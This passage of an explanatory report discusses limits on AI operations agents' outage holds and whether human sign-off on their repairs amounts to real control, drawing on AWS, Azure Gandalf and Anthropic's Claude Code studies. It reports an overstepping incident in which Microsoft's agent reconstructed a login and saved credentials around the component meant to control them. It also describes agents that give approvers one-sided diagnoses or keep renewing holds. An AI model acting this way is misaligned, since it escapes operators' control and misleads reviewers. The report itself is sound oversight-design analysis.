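AWS requires customers to set an expiry time when they start a zonal shift, a hold that diverts traffic away from one zone (*How a zonal shift works*). The initial limit can be from one minute to 72 hours (*Starting, updating, or canceling a zonal shift*). Customers must also tick a box acknowledging that the shift will reduce their capacity. They can cancel the shift early or extend it by up to three days at a time.

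AWS can also start such a shift itself if the customer has agreed in advance. An automatic shift has no fixed duration and ends when AWS determines that the zone has recovered. Customers need enough spare machines beforehand, and AWS tests this by diverting their traffic for 30 minutes about once a week, according to AWS's *About zonal autoshift*. This regular practice is a good model for agents, since Cloudflare's kill switch failed the first time engineers used it on a particular type of rule.

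Under AWS's *Precedence for zonal shifts*, only one shift can affect a given resource at a time, which limits the total capacity removed. A shift that the customer starts takes priority over an automatic one, which stays on record but doesn't move traffic.

### Evidence for an automatic freeze

Microsoft built a check of the evidence into Gandalf, which monitors software releases across Azure and automatically stops those that seem to cause faults. *Gandalf* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) describes how the system picks the responsible release when there are more than 300 deployments a day.

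Each fault on a machine counts as a vote against the components that Azure updated there beforehand and in favour of those it updated afterwards. Gandalf gives more weight to updates shortly before the fault. It then checks what share of the machines with that fault had received the update, and finally estimates whether the impact is large enough to justify a stop. Obvious problems take about five minutes to assess, and subtle ones about three hours. In the checkout example, the same errors in zone B, which still has the old version, would be strong evidence that the new version isn't the cause.

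In more than 1,200 regional deployments of the services that manage Azure, Gandalf raised 39 incidents, of which two were false alarms, so about 95% of its stops were right. In the earlier model, pausing a release lowered the expected loss even if only 44% of pauses were appropriate and nobody reviewed them. Li and colleagues also report that Gandalf caught 99.8% of faulty deployments, but it correctly stopped 37 and missed two, so the share it caught is closer to 95%.

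As with Defender, this accuracy may not carry over to a general agent, but Gandalf shows that an automatic freeze of a single release can be reliable on a very large live service.

### The same limits for an agent

A company could combine these mechanisms into five limits on an agent's holds. The times and amounts below are examples for the checkout service.

| Limit | For the checkout agent | In ordinary automation | For AI agents |
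|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Pause only the suspect release, divert only zone A | In use: Envoy, Gandalf | Google describes limits on drains |
| Time | Divert for 30 minutes, pin for a day | In use: Envoy, AWS | Only a proposal for general agents |
| Shared allowance | Keep 10% of capacity spare, counting every loss | In use: Kubernetes | Google applies one drain limit to all callers |
| Fresh evidence | Confirm the errors from a second source within the last two minutes | In use: Gandalf | Microsoft is building a check |
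| Right to lift | An engineer's command ends any hold and takes priority | In use: AWS | Google has its Red Button |

A mechanism can be in use without anyone having measured its benefit. Gandalf's results and Slack's recovery are evidence that two of the mechanisms work, but the manuals for Envoy, Kubernetes and AWS mostly explain what the settings do. There is even less evidence on agents. Papapanagiotou and colleagues say agents need their own rate limits and automatic cutoffs to stop runaway loops, and that people must be able to interrupt any agent action. They give no figures on how often these safeguards have been needed or whether they worked.

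The limits also need to differ by type of hold. A shed uses up capacity, so its limit should be a share of capacity. Frozen releases use no capacity, but ten of them may hold up ten teams, so a limit on the number of releases is more useful. For pins, the release of a security fix should trigger a review even if the pin has hours left.

### If a hold expires while everyone is asleep

In the checkout example, a 30-minute limit on the diversion that began at 03:15 would expire at 03:45. If the engineer had slept through the alarm, zone A's customers would return to the faulty version and half their checkouts would fail again. Without a limit, zones B and C might run out of capacity at midday.

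A trial return would be safer than either. At 03:45 a separate program could send 1% of zone A's customers back. If their checkouts succeed, it returns the rest in stages. If they fail, it extends the diversion and calls a second engineer. A few customers lose an order, but the trial provides fresh evidence about whether the diversion is still needed. AWS's *REL11-BP02 Fail over to healthy resources* likewise lists switching back without a waiting period as a common mistake.

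The paused release needs a different rule. When its time limit runs out, the system should call a person and leave the release paused. Resuming it could spread the fault to zones B and C, whereas leaving them on the old version overnight does little harm.

Expiry can also fail if it depends on the system that is down. According to Kanaries, a data-software company, AWS's system for starting machines relied on DynamoDB to maintain its leases on hosts, which are claims that lapse unless renewed. When DynamoDB failed in October 2025, the leases expired and the system became too congested to recover normally. The expiry times for an agent's holds should therefore be staggered and stored outside the service the agent is protecting. Envoy can add a random delay to each host's return, but this setting is off by default.

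### Renewals and full allowances

A time limit does little if an agent can keep extending it. AWS's instructions let customers extend a zonal shift at any time, with no stated limit on the number of extensions. An agent with the same freedom could keep a 30-minute diversion going from 03:15 to 08:15 through nine renewals that each looked reasonable. A stricter rule would let the agent renew once if the trial return fails. Each later renewal would need a person's approval, and the system would call increasingly senior staff until someone answered.

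If nobody answers, the company has to choose which risk it prefers. The agent could continue the diversion as long as zones B and C have enough spare capacity for the traffic expected in the next hour. This would extend the hold past its time limit, but only while a mistake would do little harm.

Caps can also block a necessary action. During the 2021 outage, Slack tried to add 1,200 machines in 14 minutes, but the system that sets up new machines was overloaded and couldn't finish most of them. The unfinished machines counted towards the maximum size of the pool, so Slack couldn't add working ones until engineers removed the unfinished ones. Envoy's 10% cap may prevent any ejection in a small pool unless the operator has switched on an option that always allows one.

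Kubernetes' disruption budgets have a similar problem. By default, a program that keeps crashing can stop an operator from draining the machine it runs on, because the budget protects its remaining copies. Kubernetes now recommends a setting that lets operators evict unhealthy copies regardless of the budget. Removing a copy that serves nobody doesn't reduce capacity, but some of these copies may have been about to recover. The exemption also relies on the health check, so a wrong check could let an agent remove working machines without using any of its allowance.

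When the allowance is full, the agent should probably refuse the extra hold, call an engineer and list the holds in force, so that the engineer can allow one more or lift another to make room. This changes the split rule slightly, since the agent would then need approval for unusually large holds as well as for repairs. AWS similarly advises having a person check before a zonal shift when the monitoring can't reliably detect false alarms or confirm that other zones have room.

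### When people lift a hold

Engineers need to be able to end a hold without the agent's approval. During the Slack outage, automation was shutting down machines while engineers were logged into them to investigate, so the engineers had to switch it off. AWS customers can likewise stop an automatic diversion, as *Canceling a zonal autoshift* explains.

People sometimes lift a hold they should have kept. In a case Li and colleagues describe, Gandalf stopped an update in an early test region because of faults in another component. The team was sure the faults were unrelated to its update and had the stop bypassed. Gandalf stopped the update again at the next stage, and this time the team investigated and found that the update was to blame. A fix was already going out when customers in that region reported problems.

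If an agent could keep reapplying a hold after someone lifted it, the right to lift it would be meaningless, but a permanent ban on further holds would have let this faulty update continue. A reasonable compromise is to let the agent keep watching and propose a second hold if it finds new evidence, with a person deciding whether to apply it. Lifting a diversion should also end the agent's control immediately but return customers gradually.

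### Measuring overuse

Four measures would help a company see whether an agent holds too much:

| Measure | Calculation |
|---|---|
| Hours spent holding | For sheds, share of capacity removed × hours; for freezes and pins, number of releases or programs × hours |
| Share lifted as unnecessary | Holds that a reviewer judged unnecessary ÷ holds that someone reviewed |
| Renewals per hold | Total renewals ÷ total holds |
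| Repair delay | Minutes that an approved repair had to wait because of a hold |

Capacity-hours are more informative than a count of holds because they reflect how much capacity each hold removes and for how long. Draining a third of capacity for six hours uses two capacity-hours, the same as draining 5% for 40 hours. The total should track the number of real incidents, so a steady rise without more incidents suggests overuse or forgotten holds.

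Suppose reviewers examine 40 holds in a month and judge 14 of them (35%) unnecessary. Under the original numbers in the earlier model, the split rule lowers the expected loss if no more than 58% of holds are unnecessary and someone reviews each one promptly. Without those reviews, the limit is 26%, so the same agent would do net harm. Each company would have to work out these limits from its own costs. It should also have engineers review a random sample of holds, because they may otherwise look only at those that caused complaints.

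The average number of renewals per hold can hide the worst cases. If 49 holds have no renewals and one has 100, the average is only two, so a company should also list its longest-running holds. It should look at repair delays individually too, because in the model a delay of about 14 minutes was enough to cancel the advantage of a well-chosen hold.

All of this requires good records. Envoy's log of ejections is optional, and AWS says another common mistake is automatic recovery that doesn't notify anyone. Google gives each agent its own identity and keeps a permanent record of its actions, so people can tell an agent's holds from an engineer's. The record should include holds that the limits blocked. If engineers often approve those holds afterwards, the cap is probably too low.

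## Whether signing off on repairs keeps people in charge

Limits on holds protect a service until an engineer arrives. After that, the split rule relies on the engineer to stop a bad repair. An engineer who automatically approves every repair still formally satisfies the rule, so the rule needs a standard for when a person is really in charge.

By a reasonable standard, a person signing off on a repair is in charge if they understand the situation, have real alternatives, have time to use them, and can refuse without a heavy penalty. In the checkout example, the engineer meets this standard at 03:25 if the screen shows both possible faults, there is time to test the database and try another fix, and customers can still buy in the meantime. The engineer meets almost none of it if the screen shows only a request to raise the connection limit while half of zone A's checkouts are failing.

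The philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) make a similar argument in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They argue that a person's presence in the decision loop isn't enough for control, because the person might influence only a minor part of what happens, lack information or options, or misjudge what the machine can do. They wrote mainly about weapons but also apply the argument to self-driving cars.

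They propose two necessary conditions. One is tracking, which means that the whole system, people and machines together, responds to the relevant facts and to the human reasons that matter in the situation. One of their examples of failure is image software that distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. It gave good results but would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. An operations agent could fail in the same way if it responded to the alert instead of to whether customers can pay.

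Tracing requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system understands what it can do and knows that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. No one meets this condition if a weapon's programmers know its limits but leave responsibility to the commanders, and the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. The same could happen if an agent's developers knew that it often mistakes a slow database for a bad release, but the engineer approving the repair didn't.

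The four-part standard applies these conditions to a single approver. Tracing requires the engineer to understand. Tracking requires that the engineer's reasons can change what the system does, which alternatives, time and freedom to refuse make possible. But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven consider everyone in the chain, and they don't think control has to come from someone who approves each action at the last moment. A hold that nobody approved at 03:12 can still be under human control if the people who allowed such holds understood when they would do harm. By the same reasoning, signing off on the repair can't make up for a holding policy that nobody thought through.

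### How a hold shapes the later decision

When the engineer opens the laptop, the agent has already made choices that affect the repair decision. Suppose the agent diverted all of zone A's customers to zones B and C at 03:15, and those zones can carry them only until traffic picks up at 07:00. The agent has then set a deadline for the repair. The engineer has more than three hours to check the repair if the agent asks for approval at 03:25, but only ten minutes if it investigates alone and asks at 06:50.

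A hold that diverts all of zone A's customers protects more orders than one that diverts 90% of them, but it removes the traffic that would show whether the new version still fails. The engineer then depends more on the agent's account of what happened earlier.

That account may also be one-sided. The agent was 70% sure that the new version was at fault, but it might write in its summary only that the version opens too many connections and needs a higher limit. An engineer who isn't told about the 30% chance of a database fault has little reason to test for it.

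Google's AI Operator partly addresses this problem. Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe a screen where the engineer can follow the agent's reasoning, comment on each step and tell it to look elsewhere, which gives the engineer more influence than a yes-or-no choice. The notes the agent hands over when it gives up save time, but they can pass on a wrong first guess, like those agents made in the SREGym tests.

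Anthropic, an AI company, took the opposite approach when it built an automatic checker for its coding agent, Claude Code. The checker approves or blocks the agent's actions in place of a person. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, it receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't talk it into a bad decision. When Anthropic also gave the checker the explanations and the results of earlier commands, it got worse at recognising actions that went beyond what the user had allowed.

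An approval screen could use the same idea as this checker, although people don't read the way it does. The screen could show the graphs and the exact command first, have the engineer enter a likely cause, and only then reveal the agent's diagnosis.

A freeze can influence the decision more directly by blocking the engineer's own fix. Suppose the agent has frozen every change in zone A except the one it proposes, a higher connection limit. The engineer can approve that change with one click. But the right repair may be to stop a runaway backup job, which the engineer can't do without first lifting the freeze. The engineer may have to work out how to do that at 3:30 in the morning.

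On the earlier figures, learning the cause before raising the limit gains $14,000 on average, minus $300 for each minute of waiting under a fitting hold. If the check takes ten minutes, the net gain is $11,000. If the freeze also locks the engineer out of diagnostic tools and the check takes 40 minutes, the gain falls to $2,000. Raising the limit immediately would yield the same amount, so the company gains nothing from the check, even though the engineer can still refuse.

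Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a thought experiment in which a captain tells a visitor, Jim, to pick one prisoner to be shot, or all of them will die. On one reading, responsibility traces back to the captain, who set up the choice. An agent can likewise leave an engineer with only bad options. Much of the responsibility then belongs to the people who decided what the agent could freeze, even though the engineer approved the repair.

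Refusing a repair may also be personally riskier for the engineer than approving it. Colleagues may ask why the engineer rejected a repair if the outage then lasts another hour, but an engineer who approves a repair that fails can point to the agent's confident diagnosis as an excuse. A company can reduce this imbalance by treating a reasoned refusal as normal in its outage reviews, even when the agent turns out to have been right.

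### How a hold makes review possible

A hold can also give the engineer more freedom. When an outage costs $1,000 a minute, the engineer has a strong reason to approve the first plausible repair. A suitable hold reduces that to $300 a minute, so the engineer can take time to ask questions.

The checkout figures show how good a reviewer has to be for sign-off to be worth the wait. Raising the limit gains $20,000 if the agent is right, which has a 70% chance, and costs $40,000 if it is wrong. Suppose the reviewer approves every correct repair and catches a share c of the wrong ones. Waiting for approval then gains, on average,

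0.7 × $20,000 − 0.3 × (1 − c) × $40,000 − W,

where W is the cost of the wait. Raising the limit immediately gains $2,000, so sign-off is better only if c is greater than W ÷ $12,000.

| During a ten-minute wait | Cost of waiting | Share of wrong repairs the reviewer must catch |
|---|---|---|
| No hold | $10,000 | More than 83% |
| Fitting hold | $3,000 | More than 25% |
| False hold | $15,000 | Even 100% isn't enough |

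Waiting for sign-off is worth the delay with only a mediocre reviewer if a fitting hold is in place, but it takes an excellent one if there is no hold. This is probably the best argument for combining holds that need no approval with human sign-off on repairs, though it depends on the hold being the right one. It also assumes that the reviewer never turns down a good repair, so in practice the reviewer would have to be somewhat better in both cases.

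### What approval rates show

The most detailed recent figures on how people review an agent's actions come from programming rather than operations. In its manual mode, Claude Code asks users for approval before it runs commands or changes files. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. Anthropic had earlier reported 93%.

A high approval rate alone doesn't prove that people review carelessly, because most requests may be safe. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests and 20 are harmful. A perfect reviewer approves 980 of them, or 98%. A reviewer who reads nothing and refuses 20 at random also approves 98%, but on average catches fewer than one of the harmful requests. Finding out whether people are paying attention therefore requires a different test.

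Anthropic ran such a test with 1,053 paid professional testers, who did coding work in an artificial environment. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it had no effect, and the researchers recorded only the tester's answer. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the evaluation was about.

Only 143 of the testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. The automatic checker blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, including 800 that the testers approved. The testers refused only six that the checker allowed, so using both would have caught 943, hardly more than the checker alone.

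These results may not apply to an on-call engineer. The testers didn't own the code and had nothing at stake, whereas an engineer would probably look more closely at a repair to a familiar service. Anthropic was also about to make the checker the default, so it had an interest in showing that manual review works badly. The decline over a session is plausible evidence of fatigue, but it comes from comparing different people, because each tester saw only one planted command.

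Still, even the early rate of 17% is below the 25% needed in the checkout example with a fitting hold. If engineers reviewed repairs the way these testers reviewed commands, the company would do better on average by letting the agent raise the limit immediately.

Data from real use suggest the same, though less clearly. Anthropic examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automatic checker. People may choose the two modes for different kinds of work, which could explain some of the gap.

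Users also avoid the requests. By Anthropic's count, 62% had either bypassed permission checks altogether or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. An engineer tired of being woken by calls might similarly give an operations agent standing permission for a whole class of repairs.

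### Fewer requests, and larger ones

People seem to engage more with plans than with individual permission requests. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Many of the rejected plans may have been safe, with users preferring another approach. But the difference suggests that users read plans and have opinions about them.

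This favours the split rule over approval for everything. A repair to a live service is more like a plan than a single command, and leaving holds to the agent reduces the number of approval requests. In an incident with eight holds and one repair, the engineer makes one decision instead of nine.

Microsoft warns, however, that if people approve only the plan, everything after it runs unchecked. Its agent can make hundreds of tool calls in one incident and change its approach between any two of them. Engineers should therefore approve a specific change to a specific target, and the system should refuse anything else. AWS's temporary credentials already work this way.

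An approval can also give an agent more access than the person realises. In an early test of Microsoft's agent, its temporary access to GitHub expired. The agent read its own source code, reconstructed the login procedure and asked a researcher to complete the login. It then saved the new credentials for later use, although a separate part of the system was supposed to control them. By completing the login, the researcher helped the agent get around that safeguard.

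Automatic checkers make similar mistakes about consent. Anthropic tested its checker on 52 real cases in which Claude Code had gone further than the user wanted, and the checker missed 17% of them. In most of the misses it examined, the checker had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as approval. For example, asking an agent to "clean up" a proposed change doesn't authorise it to overwrite the code's history. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, and most repairs under the split rule are changes of that kind.

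Experienced users of Claude Code still supervise it. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and people grant more autonomy as they gain experience. But experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, according to The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which reproduces part of an Anthropic study. Anthropic describes this as a change of strategy, from approving each action beforehand to stepping in when something goes wrong.

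That strategy works for a programmer who is watching the screen, but an on-call engineer is usually asleep or doing something else when the agent first acts. Even so, the right to lift a hold may give that engineer more real influence than another approval button would.

### When the machine also chooses the action

Research on automation in aircraft, factories and other settings suggests that people have more trouble when a machine chooses an action for them than when it only analyses the situation. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend this idea in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, having supported it with a meta-analysis in 2014. "DOA" means degree of automation, or how much of a task the machine does. The lumberjack effect, named after the saying that taller trees fall harder, is that more automation helps while it works but does more damage to performance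 when it fails.

The meta-analysis combined 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation. Few of them reported the size of their effects, so the researchers ranked the conditions in each experiment and calculated how closely the ranks matched, on a scale from −1 to 1. More automation went with better performance while it worked (0.51), but with worse performance when people suddenly had to take over (−0.34) and poorer awareness of what the system was doing (−0.29).

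The pattern was much stronger in six experiments that compared machines that only analysed information with machines that also selected an action. The correlations were 0.68 for normal operation and −0.90 after a breakdown. They measure how consistent the pattern was, not how much harm a breakdown did. Six experiments is also a small sample, and most of the participants across all 18 experiments were students.

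Under the split rule, an agent both names the cause and proposes the repair, which puts it on the riskier side of this divide. The meta-analysis recommends keeping people involved in choosing actions if they may need to take over. An agent could offer them two repairs, with the evidence for each, instead of a single repair to approve. For the checkout service, the two repairs might be raising the limit and stopping the backup job.

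The effect may be weaker among experts. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested licensed nuclear power crews in a full-scale simulator. The crews' awareness of the situation improved with more automation, and the expected effects on workload and on handling failures did not appear. Jamieson and Skraaning advise caution when applying results from simple tasks to complex jobs.

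Wickens and colleagues reply that the experiment didn't properly test their idea, because a valve in the plant failed while the software guiding the crews kept working. The questions in the awareness test were also about which readings were important, not what the readings currently were. They accept that their own meta-analysis lacked realistic studies of experts and regard the question as open. Neither side has tested well how experts respond when the advice itself is wrong, which is the situation an engineer faces when reviewing a wrong diagnosis.

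### Losing the skill to refuse

Refusing a bad repair takes knowledge that people may lose if agents do most of the work. Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983 in *Ironies of Automation*, a paper on industrial control rooms. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave operators with the rest, including unusual failures. The operators need more skill than before but get less practice. She also pointed out that if a computer takes over decisions because it can weigh more factors more quickly, a person can't fully check those decisions as they happen.

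Suppose an engineer used to handle 40 incidents a year, and agents now resolve 90% of them alone, about the share Malik reports for familiar kinds of incident. The engineer now handles only four a year, all of which the agents couldn't solve.

The split rule would probably wear away engineers' skills unevenly. They would keep deciding on repairs, but they would rarely have to notice a fault early and choose what to freeze or shed. They would still need those skills if the agent failed, if someone had pressed Google's Red Button, or if they had to judge whether a hold already in place was a mistake.

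The best-known recent measurement of such a loss comes from medicine. In 2025 *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* published a study by Budzyń and colleagues of four Polish centres where doctors had started using AI to find growths during colonoscopies. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after the centres introduced it. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

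The drop is large, but the study was observational. The patients or the doctors' workload may also have changed over those months, so the result doesn't prove that using AI weakened the doctors' skills. Nobody seems to have published a comparable measurement for on-call engineers. A company could make one by timing its engineers as they diagnose simulated faults without the agent, once before introducing it and again a year later.

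By contrast, Papapanagiotou and colleagues at Google consider it "counterproductive" to artificially preserve manual skills that can't keep up with the growing volume of work. They want engineers to set limits on agents, assemble the incident records used to grade them, and supervise their behavior. They make the same argument about software. If AI leads to four to ten times as much code, reviewing it line by line will exhaust people and lead to rubber-stamping, so engineers should review designs, goals and policies before the AI writes the code.

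This view has considerable merit. Microsoft complains that approving every action leaves people running the system one click at a time, which also implies that clicking does little to maintain their skill. Google's plan fits the philosophical account of control, which allows people to exercise control by designing the system well beforehand.

But Google's own design still depends on engineers who can handle incidents. AI Operator hands the cases it can't solve to engineers, and Google grades its agents against answers that experts have confirmed. If those experts stop handling incidents, they may get worse at both solving the hard cases and confirming answers. Automation bias could also affect the grading, since engineers may accept the software's suggested answers without checking them properly.

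Engineers need to recognise when draining a zone would overload the others, but they don't need to remember the commands for doing it. They can maintain that judgement by diagnosing some minor incidents before they see the agent's explanation. A hold makes this practice less disruptive, because fewer customers are affected while the engineer thinks.

### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

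European law will require human oversight of some AI systems, but not necessarily approval of each action. Under Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, developers must design systems the Act classifies as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight measures must match the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting.

Under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, the people overseeing a high-risk AI system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, monitor it for malfunctions and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse that output, stop the system safely and stay aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name. Article 14 doesn't require a person to confirm each decision, except under a special rule for identifying people by their biometric data.

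The split rule could therefore be compatible with Article 14 even though holds go ahead without approval, as long as people can understand, reverse and stop them. An approval gate alone wouldn't be enough if the engineer couldn't interpret the agent's diagnosis. Of the four parts of the standard, Article 14 covers understanding and the ability to refuse quite well, but it doesn't mention time pressure or the consequences a person might face for refusing.

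Most operations agents probably fall outside the high-risk class. The relevant category in Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, is critical infrastructure. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, it covers AI used as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. An agent at a large cloud provider or a power company might qualify, but an online shop's checkout agent almost certainly doesn't.

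Much depends on the meaning of "safety component". According to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, a system qualifies under the European Commission's guidance if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or if its failure would endanger them. Under the second condition, an agent that a power company uses only to keep its servers running might count if a wrong shed could cut off the control room.

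A company can't avoid a high-risk classification by adding an approval gate. The law firm Cuatrecasas reports that the Commission's draft guidelines base the classification on a system's intended purpose, so a system can be high-risk even when people are involved in its decisions.

None of these duties applies yet. The high-risk rules were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published on 24 July, postponed them. They will now apply to systems in Annex III from 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, and to high-risk AI built into products from 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope, a leasing industry association. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* notes that the substance of the obligations is otherwise the same.

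### Telling real sign-off from nominal sign-off

The same approval button can give an engineer real control in one incident and almost none in the next. The table applies the four-part standard to different versions of the checkout incident, and its verdicts are judgements, not measurements.

| Situation when the agent asks for approval | Weakest point | Is the sign-off real? |
|---|---|---|
| The diversion is safe for three hours, and the engineer can test the database | None | Yes |
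| The screen shows only the agent's preferred diagnosis | Understanding | Only if the engineer looks further |
| The freeze blocks every fix except the agent's | Alternatives | No |
| Zones B and C will run out of capacity in ten minutes | Time | Mostly not |
| It is the engineer's sixtieth request of the shift | Understanding | Probably not |
| The company criticises engineers whose refusals prolong outages | Freedom to refuse | Doubtful |

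Only one of these problems, the one-sided screen, arises at the approval gate. The agent's earlier holds cause the blocked fix and the short deadline, while the company's choices cause the flood of requests and the criticism. A company that wants people to stay in charge therefore has to design the holds with the later decision in mind. For instance, it could require the agent to ask for approval while the diversion still has at least an hour of spare capacity, and let engineers make their own repairs during any freeze.

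The company can also measure whether reviewers catch mistakes. In a drill where nothing reaches the live system, it can safely plant wrong repairs among an agent's proposals, as Anthropic did with commands. If a team reviewed 20 planted repairs in a year, it would stop about ten if it caught half, and about three if it did no better than Anthropic's testers. The company could compare its reviewers' catch rate with the rate that its own costs require, which was 25% in the checkout example with a fitting hold and 83% without one. Twenty cases are too few to settle a close comparison, but they are enough to tell a team that catches half from one that does no better than Anthropic's testers.
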